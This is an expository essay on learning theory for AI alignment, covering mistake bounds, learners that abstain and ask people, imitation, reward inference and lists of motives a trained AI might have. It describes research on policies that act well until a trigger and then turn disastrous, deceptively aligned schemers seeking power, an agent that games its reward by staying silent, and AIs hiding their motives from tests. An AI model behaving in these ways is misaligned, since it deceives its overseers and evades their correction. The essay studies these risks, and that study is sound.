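Suppose a learner has only two hypotheses. One is the intended behaviour, which is the target. The other is identical except at one moment, unknown in advance, when it does something disastrous. The mistake bound is one, but every correct answer before that moment fits both hypotheses, so the learner can't tell them apart in time, and its one mistake may be the disaster.

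If the learner follows whichever hypothesis has more weight, the outcome depends entirely on the prior, because a billion correct answers don't change the ratio between the two weights.

### Copies that depart late

Any class that contains all programs includes hypotheses like the second one. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) construct one from each program that imitates a trusted person. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until a particular event first happens, then switches to a different policy. If the extra code to recognise the event and compute the new policy takes Δ bits, the copy has at least 2^-Δ times the original's weight, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. For 20 bits, 2^-Δ is about one in a million.

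More training data helps very little. It rules out copies whose trigger has already occurred, but simple events keep happening for the first time. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

A share of one in a million may not affect a majority vote, but a system that searches for high reward may find it. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from a base model that predicts human text. Cohen and colleagues prove that, once the trigger has occurred, a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward with a total penalty of at most about Δ bits, even if no human in the training data would ever behave that way.

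They also ran an experiment in which an agent built on the language model Mixtral played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a penalty limit of 20 nats (about 29 bits) per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student still earned half the maximum reward. The experiment had no delayed trigger. It supports only the claims that a predictor assigns some probability to simple behaviour people wouldn't show, and that training for reward can amplify that behaviour.

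### Saying "I don't know"

A learner with two hypotheses can avoid all mistakes by asking a person when the two disagree, which takes only one question. With a larger class, the learner can need far more questions.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that may say "I don't know" but must never give a wrong answer. An opponent still picks the questions, and the learner sees the correct answer whenever it abstains. The simplest such learner answers only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each abstention therefore eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. For 1,000 hypotheses, the worst case is 999 abstentions, compared with 9 mistakes when wrong answers are allowed.

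The heat settings from the first example show why. Suppose all seven settings are safe and the learner is asked about them in order, from 1 to 7. On each question, exactly one of the remaining rules gives "unsafe", and that rule might be the target, so the learner has to abstain all seven times. The halving algorithm predicts "safe" for the first six settings and makes one mistake, at setting 7.

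The worst case doesn't apply to every class. A class containing every yes/no pattern on 19 inputs has 524,288 rules, but the learner can memorise the answers and abstain only 19 times. Li and colleagues also give an infinite class that takes only three abstentions. The learner has to state the distance from any given point in a plane to a hidden point, and three distances are enough to locate the hidden point. The learner needs fewer abstentions when each answer eliminates many hypotheses. Late-departing hypotheses can require many abstentions, because each may depart at a different time, so that each answer eliminates only one.

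Suppose the target has a 40-bit description and the learner considers every hypothesis with at least the target's weight. There may be 2^40 of them, so the learner may abstain about 1.1 trillion times, as often as a learner that follows a single hypothesis may be wrong. But abstentions are harmless if someone is there to answer.

### Trading mistakes for questions

Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of times the learner must abstain. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gives a method for any finite class H. With one mistake allowed, the learner follows the majority if the minority has fewer than √|H| hypotheses, and otherwise abstains.

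Each abstention then eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most √|H| times before its mistake. The mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √|H| members. From then on the learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, so it abstains at most another √|H| times. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the total from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|).

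The same calculation solves a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, we have to try every floor from the bottom up. With two, we can skip floors until the first egg breaks, then use the second to check the floors we just skipped. Each broken egg corresponds to a mistake, except for the last egg, which we keep for the floor-by-floor search.

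With k mistakes allowed, the learner needs at most (k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. The table uses the better formula for one mistake and ordinary halving where it needs no abstentions:

| Mistakes allowed | Abstentions for 1,000 hypotheses | Abstentions for 2^40 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 1 | about 45 | about 1.5 million |
| 2 | 30 | 30,963 |
| 3 | 22 | 4,096 |
| 9 | 0 | 160 |
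| 40 | 0 | 0 |

For the larger class, at a million answers a year, allowing one mistake reduces the time people need from 1.1 million years to 18 months. That is worthwhile if mistakes are harmful but not disastrous. If the first mistake could be the disaster, only the top row, which allows no mistakes, is relevant.

These figures are for the worst class of each size. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2016) defines a version of the Littlestone dimension that gives the number of abstentions a particular class needs for a given number of allowed mistakes.

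*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in a setting where inputs come at random from one unknown source, but an opponent can insert any number of others. Abstaining on the inserted inputs doesn't count against the learner. Over T rounds, for any α between 0 and 1, a learner must in the worst case make on the order of T^α mistakes or abstain on ordinary inputs on the order of T^(1−α) times. Over a million rounds, it can't keep both its mistakes and its abstentions on ordinary inputs far below 1,000.

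### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

A learner can ask less often if it ignores implausible hypotheses. But it must not ignore the target, even when the target is in the minority.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If most members wrongly believe that an action is harmless, a majority vote permits it. To be certain of avoiding this mistake, the committee would have to listen to whichever member predicts the most harm. To stop far-fetched theories from blocking everything, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's plausibility by the harm it predicts, and take their risk estimate from the theory with the highest product. They prove that with enough independent data from one source, this estimate is at least as high as the true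 risk.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use similar caution to imitate a trusted person, the demonstrator. The target is the demonstrator's policy, which may be partly random. The imitator chooses each action as follows:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by current weight.
2. It puts a model on a shortlist if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
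3. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. If any model on the shortlist gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action without asking.

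Theorem 2 in the paper states that the true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. When the true model generates the data, the expected value of 1 divided by its current weight never rises. That value starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. If it never does, the model's weight stays above α, which keeps the model on the shortlist.

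Theorem 1 limits how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α^-3 × (24/w + 12).

With two actions, w = 10^-6 and α = 10^-8, the true model stays on the shortlist with 99% probability, but the limit on the sum of cubes is about 5 × 10^31. If the imitator asked about every answer, at 12 billion answers a week, the sum would take about 8 × 10^19 years to reach that limit. Reducing the chance of losing the true model from 1% to one in a million would multiply the limit by 10^12. The sum of cubes can also stay finite while the number of questions grows forever, provided the questions become rarer.

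Since α must be below w, the limit grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. Each extra bit in the target's description therefore makes the limit about 16 times larger. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

In a toy experiment, the imitator asked far less often than the theorem's limit allows. It played a travel agency employee who describes suitable restaurants for three fussy clients. Each model consisted of 12 probabilities, each 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 531,441 models. With α = 10^-14, the imitator asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this case is about 2 × 10^50.

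The theorem has to cover models that agree with the demonstrator for a long time before departing from it, but the experiment had none. Its 531,441 models disagreed about ordinary requests, so each answer from the demonstrator counted against many of them. The low number of questions is therefore an encouraging result for common faults, but it isn't evidence about rare ones.

The guarantee against bad outcomes also weakens over time. While the true model is on the shortlist, no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if the demonstrator always chose. Over ten steps, that factor could compound to 2^10, or 1,024. The paper's general bound accounts for this accumulation. With the numbers above, it is informative only if the bad outcome's probability under the demonstrator is less than about one in 10^(16 billion), so it works best for things the demonstrator would never do.

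Nobody can run the imitator on a realistic class, and Cohen and colleagues (2024) call finding a practical approximation an open question. An ensemble of networks might help, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important hypotheses. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points to evidence that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike, so they may fail to disagree when it matters.

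### How much weight do malign hypotheses have?

Christiano's objection to the imitator included a case in which even a majority vote fails. There are N hypotheses and N decisions, and on each decision one hypothesis differs from all the rest. Usually that hypothesis is wrong, but on one decision it is the target, and all the others give the same catastrophic action. A majority vote would take that action, even though it may make no other mistake. A learner that can't risk the catastrophe has to keep asking until that decision comes, which may take nearly N questions.

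Kosoy replied with a simpler scheme, where the number of times the learner asks depends on how many such hypotheses there are. The learner has two possible actions, and each hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. Kosoy assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have a weight of at most ε. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ, then adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It takes an action if that action leads by more than ε or if all the survivors agree on it, and otherwise it asks.

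Malign hypotheses can shift the difference between the totals by at most ε. If one action's total is higher by more than ε, it would still be higher if only the harmless hypotheses were counted, and Kosoy assumes that following those is safe.

To count the questions, let p be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. The learner asks only if the two sides differ by at most ε, so the larger side has a weight of at most (p + ε)/2. The answer eliminates one side, and the new total is at most (p + ε)/2. The amount by which p exceeds ε therefore at least halves with each question. After about log2(1/ε) questions, p is at most 2ε. Every survivor has a weight of at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ remain, and each further question eliminates at least one of them. The total is at most about

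log2(1/ε) + 2ε/δ.

For a 40-bit target, δ is 2^-40. If the malign hypotheses have a combined weight of 2^-30, the learner asks at most about 30 + 2,048 = 2,078 questions, compared with 1.1 trillion if it must wait for every hypothesis to agree. People giving a million answers a year could answer 2,078 questions in less than a day.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions when the person's behaviour isn't random, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, because a malign hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. By the formula, the number of questions could then reach about 2.5 × 10^30. If the hypotheses are a trillion bits long, 100 bits is one part in ten billion, so knowing both lengths roughly wouldn't show whether the malign one is that much shorter.

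Christiano raised two further problems. Tracking the malign hypotheses as well could make each prediction take ε/δ times as much computation as running a single hypothesis. Many AI systems could also all stop to ask at once, at a time when a sudden halt might itself be dangerous. Kosoy had pointed out a related gap in the assumptions, since a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

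Much of the debate about the ratio concerned malign hypotheses that simulate a universe whose inhabitants try to influence the AI through its predictions. Kosoy first argued that if such hypotheses describe our data unusually briefly, we are probably living in such a simulation and have worse problems than AI. Kosoy later withdrew the argument. A hypothesis has to specify where in its universe the AI's data come from, and one whose simulators target only important decisions can do this in fewer bits, so it can be shorter than the true hypothesis even if we aren't in a simulation.

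Kosoy then proposed a different prior, which gives every hypothesis a large allowance for locating the data, so the simulators lose that advantage. Christiano worried that attackers would exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect malign and true hypotheses alike and leave the ratio between them roughly unchanged.

They also disagreed about when malign hypotheses would start predicting wrongly. Cohen expected many to do so at the same important moments, so one question could eliminate many of them. Christiano replied that if everyone focused on those moments, a competent attacker would choose another. With a billion questions and two billion attackers, some good opportunity would remain unguarded. Cohen answered that a disagreement between shortlisted models can trigger a question at any time, so the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous.

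Cohen's answer works if the learner compares all the relevant hypotheses and people can answer every question. But it doesn't show that the questions would be few, because their number depends on ε/δ, which nobody has measured. We can't infer ε/δ from the system's behaviour, since the malign hypotheses agree with everything seen so far.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Another approach is to make sure that no single mistake is very dangerous. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) is about a learner whose every action carries some chance of catastrophe. The learner never sees these chances and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The target is now the mentor's policy, and the learner's performance is measured by how far its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls below the mentor's.

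The paper's first result is negative. If the learner asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, even though the mentor would certainly avoid it. The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many short sections. Each section has its own safe action, and learning it gives no clue about the safe actions in the other sections.

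For example, suppose there are 100,000 sections, 1,000 questions and 100 million rounds. The questions cover at most 1% of the sections, so the learner guesses in the rest and is wrong about half the time. With the constants set to 1, each wrong guess carries a risk of at most five in a million. But the learner makes about 50 million wrong guesses, and its chance of surviving them all is about 10^-54.

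The policies in this example have no finite mistake bound, because more rounds allow more sections. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that if the mentor's policy comes from a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, the learner's total added risk and the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor both go to zero as the number of rounds grows. A finite VC dimension is enough for the same result if the situations are partly random, so that an opponent can't pick them exactly.

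The learner queries the mentor at random in a small share of rounds to learn the mentor's policy, which limits the number of mistakes. It also queries the mentor whenever it is about to take an action that it has never seen the mentor take in a similar situation, which limits the risk of each mistake.

The check relies on an assumption that the paper calls local generalization. Under this assumption, if the learner takes an action that the mentor took in a different situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be if the mentor chose the action in the new situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations. The learner doesn't need to know the constant L.

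*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) generalises the method and shows that the total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times the largest risk per mistake, so a small class is useful here. Suppose one of the 208-bit adapters matched the mentor and the check limited the risk of each mistake to one in a million. If the learner saw the mentor's choice in every round, its total added risk would be at most about 0.02%. If it saw a random 1% of those choices, it could make 100 times as many mistakes, and the limit would be about 2%. For a billion-bit class, the same calculation gives a limit far above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

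The sequel also covers agents that have to earn reward in a world where some actions are irreversible. Without help, an agent may have no way to tell which of two untried actions leads to lasting success and which to lasting failure. If it can ask a mentor questions, its average reward approaches the mentor's or better, while the rate at which it asks goes to zero.

That share can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, it falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, getting the share down to 1% takes 10^8 rounds if n is 1, 10^16 if n is 3, and 10^44 if n is 10. The number of questions can also grow in proportion to the number of possible actions, which is a serious problem for a system that writes whole paragraphs.

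A clear advantage of the similarity check over Kosoy's scheme is that it doesn't depend on the weight of malign hypotheses. If a late-departing policy suggests an action the mentor has never taken in a similar situation, the learner asks the mentor. The remaining danger is a situation that looks familiar but in which the mentor's usual action has become disastrous.

Local generalization rules this out by assumption. The 2025 paper gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot normally carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues argue, a good description would treat the two spots as very different. But then the similarity check has to detect that difference, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations is far from trivial. Without the assumption, any mistake could be fatal, so the learner would have to avoid mistakes entirely.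 The 2024 paper proves that this is impossible in general, even when situations are partly random and the VC dimension is finite.

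## Can what people want be captured by a small class of reward functions?

Plaut and colleagues' bound on total risk grows with the number of mistakes, so the number of bits needed to specify the intended behaviour matters even where mistakes are dangerous.

A description of what people are trying to achieve may be much shorter than a list of what they would do in every situation. A reward function gives each outcome a score, and the intended behaviour is to choose the option whose outcome scores highest. If the score is a weighted sum of a few features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, the hypothesis class contains every possible set of weights. The target is still the intended behaviour, and realizability means that some set of weights produces it.

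### Learning a reward from surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) makes the strongest formal case for a small class. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour. In the paper, an agent acts for a person in a series of tasks, which an opponent may choose. Each option has d features whose sizes add up to at most 1, and the person gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1. A task can also have a known reward. For example, a self-driving car might earn a known reward for parking in a gap, while the person's weights cover courtesy, such as not boxing in neighbouring cars.

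If the agent's choice scores lower than the best option by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and shows the agent the best option. Each surprise counts as a mistake. The agent limits their number as follows:

1. The possible weights form a cube in d dimensions. The agent encloses it in a ball of radius √d.
2. It acts as if the centre of the ball were the person's true weights.
3. After a surprise, the agent compares its own choice with the person's. By the centre's weights, its own choice was at least as good. By the true weights, the person's choice was better by more than ε.
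4. The true weights must therefore lie on one particular side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and encloses the rest in the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched ball. The centre of the ellipsoid is its next guess.
5. By a standard result in geometry, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one.
6. The agent never discards weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones, because differences that small can't change the comparison between two options by more than ε. The ellipsoid therefore always contains a ball of radius ε/4, even if the true weights lie in a corner of the cube.
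7. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the total volume can shrink by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d. After M surprises, M/(2(d + 1)) is therefore at most d ln(4√d/ε).

Hence

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε).

For ten features, each surprise is guaranteed to remove only about 4% of the volume, and for 1,000 features only 0.05%. The halving algorithm removes half of its list every time. Most of the difference comes from the ellipsoid, which adds back weights the agent has already ruled out.

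An agent that keeps the exact region and guesses its centre of gravity does much better. Any flat cut through the centre of gravity removes at least 37% of the volume, by a theorem of Grünbaum that Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, apply to a similar problem. Repeating the argument with this figure gives at most about 2.2 × d × ln(4/ε) surprises:

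| Features | Tolerance | Bound with ellipsoids | Bound with centres of gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,064 | 80 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 14.3 million | 8,042 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 18.9 million | 13,062 |

At a million corrections a year, people would need 14 years to make 14.3 million corrections but only three days to make 8,042. The centre of gravity is hard to compute exactly in many dimensions, though random sampling can approximate it. No method can guarantee far fewer mistakes, because Amin and colleagues prove that an opponent can force on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

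The agent needs far fewer demonstrations if it can design the tasks itself. Amin and colleagues give every state of a small world its own weight and have the person show what they would do in every state at once. The agent can then run a binary search on every weight in parallel. At a tolerance of 0.1, four demonstrations are enough for any number of states, but in a world with 1,000 states those four contain about 4,000 yes/no answers.

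### Small shortfalls and imperfect teachers

Shortfalls below the tolerance don't count as mistakes, but many of them could add up to serious harm. Several papers from 2026 instead limit the total shortfall, for an agent that sees the person's choice in every round. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the total below 13√d over any number of rounds, where d is the number of features and the weights and options are vectors of length at most 1. The limit is about 40 for ten features and about 400 for 1,000. A single choice can fall short by at most 2, so these limits equal the total shortfall from about 20 and 200 of the worst possible choices.

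*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) shows that an opponent can always force a total shortfall of about √d. Sakaue also notes that a finite total doesn't limit the number of imperfect choices, since there could be infinitely many with ever smaller shortfalls. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) does limit that number if all features are whole numbers within a fixed range and every task has a single best option.

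*Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound proportional to d that holds even if the person chooses imperfectly, as long as their choice is at least as good as the agent's by the person's own standard.

*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) covers tasks where only the ranking of the weights matters, such as picking the best few items from a list, and allows up to C choices to be wrong. Each choice shows that some items outrank others. If these comparisons form a cycle, at least one choice was wrong, and the algorithm starts again. The total shortfall is at most on the order of (C + 1) × d log d. Without wrong choices, we could also run the halving algorithm on the rankings. With ten features, there are 3.6 million possible rankings, so the halving algorithm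 would make at most 21 mistakes.

### How few questions are enough in practice

These bounds are useful only if a short list of features covers what people care about, which it can in simple settings. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) designed something like a driving test to check whether a robot already has the right reward. In a small grid world with a goal, dry land and water, two questions are enough. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering around, and the other checks that it prefers land to water.

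They also built tests for a driving simulator from the preferences of a simulated person. One test with only six questions correctly classified every reward function they tried. In a pilot study using real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. The approach assumes that the robot consistently pursues one reward built from the same features as the person's. A policy that departs from the intended behaviour only after some later event could pass the test.

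Work on language models applies the same idea to individual users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of base rewards, which a neural network learns from the judgements of many people. To find a new user's weights, the system asks the user to choose between the pairs of responses it is least certain about. After 10 to 20 questions, it can adapt the model's answers to the user. In a test, real users preferred the adapted answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time.

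Ten choices between two responses can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of user, so describing how one user differs from another may take very few bits. But most of the information about what people want is already in the base rewards, so the ten answers don't have to supply it.

Three other papers also work with a limited set of dimensions. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses language models to condense people's reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas into a few named dimensions. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) treats each user's preferences as points on a low-dimensional surface within a larger space. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) scores responses on attributes such as correctness and cost, then works out which new comparisons a person's earlier choices already settle, much as the cuts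 in Amin and colleagues' proof do. All three assume that a few dimensions are enough, so good results show that the assumption is useful but can't rule out that something important is missing.

### Principles extracted from preference data

If a few written principles explained people's judgements, the class could be very small. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding such principles automatically. A language model is given pairs of responses, with the one people preferred marked, and suggests reasons for the preference. The method groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the judgements, and keeps the best. A second model then judges new pairs using only the resulting list, called a constitution.

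To check that the list of principles carries real information, every label in a set of human judgements was reversed. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels by default and with 66% when it followed principles extracted from 65 examples.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on three datasets with six sets of models. With lists of 30 principles, a language model matched 64.5% of people's judgements on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An improved method for writing the principles raised this to 65.5%.

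At that accuracy, the length of the list hardly affects the earlier bound of about 2.4 × (L + m) mistakes. A list that matches 65% of a million judgements leaves m, the number of unmatched corrections, at 350,000, so the bound exceeds 840,000 mistakes, while tossing a coin would give about 500,000. Some of the unmatched judgements may be noise, since people disagree, but the principles clearly don't yet describe what people want.

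The principles also leave much of the judgement to whoever applies them. Clifford and colleagues found that a language model's overall judgement matched a simple majority vote among the same principles on only 73% of pairs, rising to 78% with the improved principles. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed 72% of the time about which response it favoured. A single model agreed with itself 80.5% of the time when asked again. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the judging model's own preferences, which are not included in a count of the words in the list.

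### The length of a written specification

AI companies write much longer descriptions of the behaviour they want. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has roughly 23,000 words, or 30,000 tokens at about 1.3 tokens per word. If all possible tokens get equal weight, the constitution takes about 470,000 bits, using the earlier figure of 15.6 bits per token. With a language model as the prior, the total falls to about 87,000 bits if the model encodes the text at 2.9 bits per token, like the earlier billion-parameter network.

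| Description | Approximate bits | Time to supply as many corrections at a million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 words, equal weights for all tokens | 470,000 | under six months |
| 23,000 words, language model as prior | 87,000 | about a month |
| All 7 billion weights of a network | 112 billion | 112,000 years |

The first two rows are mistake bounds only if some text of that length produces exactly the intended behaviour when given to a particular, fixed model. The text depends on how the model interprets words such as "honest" and "harm", so that interpretation is part of the description language. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that the same text would produce different behaviour in a different model. A passage that people understand from context could need many more words, or many corrections, before a model applied it as intended.

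### Are human values too complex?

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that human values can't be reduced to a simple formula, and that leaving out one part could ruin the result. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our sense of boredom. It might fill the future by repeating a single ideal experience over and over.

The argument doesn't establish how many bits it takes to specify human values, so it is compatible with a finite mistake bound. But it is a reason not to rely on average accuracy. A description that leaves out boredom might match people's judgements in nearly every ordinary case, since few such cases involve endless repetition.

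A common reply is that a trained model has already learned the concepts it needs, so people only have to point to the right ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, list 2.1 million features in GPT-4o. If the intended reward were a weighted sum of 100 of them, choosing the features would take about 1,575 bits, and giving each an 8-bit weight would take another 800. A weighted vote would then make at most about 2,375 mistakes, and people could supply that many corrections in less than a day.

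Both sides could be right, because human values may take billions of bits to describe from scratch and only a few thousand given a trained model. But nobody has shown that 100 of the model's features, or any other number, are enough to specify what people want. A model that contains a concept also may not act on it, since that depends on any goals the AI has.

### Behaviour doesn't settle preferences

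Suppose a driver keeps boxing in the neighbouring cars. The driver may want to leave them room but park badly, or may want to annoy the neighbours and park well. Each explanation combines a reward with what Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call a planner, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. Their paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, shows that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, so even knowing what someone would do in every situation wouldn't reveal what they want.

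Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a prior based on description length isn't enough to pick out the correct explanation of a person's behaviour. Given a sensible explanation, we can reverse both what the person wants and how they act on it, so that they want the opposite and always fail to get it. This adds only a few bits. Other explanations are even shorter than the sensible one, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. That description only has to specify the behaviour, while the sensible one also has to identify which actions are errors.

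These explanations all predict the same corrections, so a learner that only has to match the corrections can treat them as one hypothesis. Its mistake bound still holds. Which explanation is right matters if we want an AI system to do better than the people who correct it. A system that adopted the reversed reward and pursued it competently would do the opposite of what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that without assumptions about human error, we can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

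Milder versions of the problem occur in existing data. Findeis and colleagues cite evidence that people who rate answers sometimes favour assertive or grammatical ones over truthful ones. If we want truthful answers, those ratings are wrong corrections, and they accumulate as long as people keep making them. Oki and Sakaue's method can handle a limited number of wrong choices, but it detects them through circular comparisons. A consistent preference for assertive answers would never produce such comparisons, and the learner would give assertiveness a positive weight.

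Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about which behaviour counts as an error. Amin and colleagues, for example, assume that the person always shows the best option. Choosing between a reward and its reverse takes only one bit of information, but observing behaviour cannot provide it. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they seem to share assumptions about what counts as an error, and developers could try to write these down.

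### Missing features

The bounds for weighted features also fail if the list of features leaves out something people care about. If two options have the same listed features but only one is safe, the agent can't tell them apart, so an opponent can present such pairs forever and force any number of mistakes.

A longer list of features reduces this risk. With centres of gravity and a tolerance of 0.1, each extra feature raises the bound by only about eight mistakes, so adding 1,000 irrelevant features raises it by about 8,000. Brown and colleagues point to methods that let a robot detect when its features can't explain a person's input and ask for a new feature. These methods help only if someone gives an input that reveals the missing feature, which may not happen before a rare disaster.

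Giving every possible state of the world its own weight would leave nothing out, but the class of reward functions would be enormous. A world described by just 30 yes/no facts has about 1.07 billion states, so the bound would be about 8.6 billion mistakes.

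## Can the goals a trained AI might have be listed?

A trained AI may have a goal that differs from what people want, and a list of possible goals might help observers identify that goal. Here the observers are the learners, and the target is the AI's actual goal. In each round, the observers predict the AI's next action, watch what it does, and discard every goal that would have led it to act differently. Realizability means that the AI's goal is on the list.

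Suppose a goal consists of 20 concerns, such as pleasing users, finishing tasks or gaining influence, and each concern has one of ten strengths. There are then 10^20 possible goals, but the halving algorithm makes at most 66 wrong predictions, because log2 of 10^20 is about 66.4. The list could instead contain every goal that can be stated in 50 words. At about 10 bits a word, which is between the earlier figures for arbitrary text and for text a language model would write, that gives about 2^500 goals and a bound of about 500 mistakes.

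Squaring the number of goals only doubles the mistake bound, so the length of the list is rarely the problem. But the bound also requires that the AI's true goal is on the list, stays the same, and leads to a definite prediction in every situation. Developers can already predict an AI's answer to an ordinary request by running a copy, so they want to know its goal to predict what it would do in situations they can't stage convincingly, such as a real chance to escape human control.

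### What goes on the list

The best-known lists sort AIs by their reasons for behaving well in training. Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes three kinds of model. An internally aligned model wants what its developers are training it to want. A corrigibly aligned model wants to follow whatever goal its developers have, and uses its knowledge of the world to work out what that is. A deceptively aligned model has a different goal and behaves well only so that it can pursue that goal later. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (SGD is a common form of gradient descent) compares the three, in order, to Jesus, who shares God's will, Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, and Blaise Pascal, who obeys God because he expects to gain by it.

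*Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, adds further distinctions. A "training saint" pursues whatever the training process rewards. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A schemer also works for reward, but only as a way to gain power later. The fourth kind of AI doesn't aim at reward, but has learned some other goal that happened to produce good performance in training.

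*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) derives its list from the training process. Training strengthens whatever parts of an AI led to rewarded behaviour. For each possible motive, we can therefore ask how far an AI that acted on it would cause the motive to survive into the released system. Three groups do best:

| Group | Why the motive survives training | Likely conduct after release |
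|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | The AI wants reward, or wants to keep its influence | Probably keeps following local incentives |
| Schemers | The AI needs influence to reach some long-term goal | Tries to gain long-term power |
| Kludges | A patchwork of drives happens to earn the highest reward | Depends on the drives, and may resemble conduct in training |

The goal the developers intended is missing from the table because real reward signals have flaws. If an AI can score higher by disobeying an instruction, training favours disobedience. Mallen and Shlegeris don't rule out the intended goal, though, because training is never thorough enough to eliminate every goal that earns less reward. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more.

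Picking one of three groups takes only 1.6 bits, but the halving algorithm can't use a group as a hypothesis. The "schemer" group, for example, covers almost every long-term goal. Observers can predict that a schemer will seek power, since power helps with nearly all such goals, but they can't predict what it will do once it has power.

A test can sometimes distinguish an AI that wants reward from one that wants to keep its influence. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. The first kind of AI accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, but the second declines because accepting would expose it.

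### Characters learned from text

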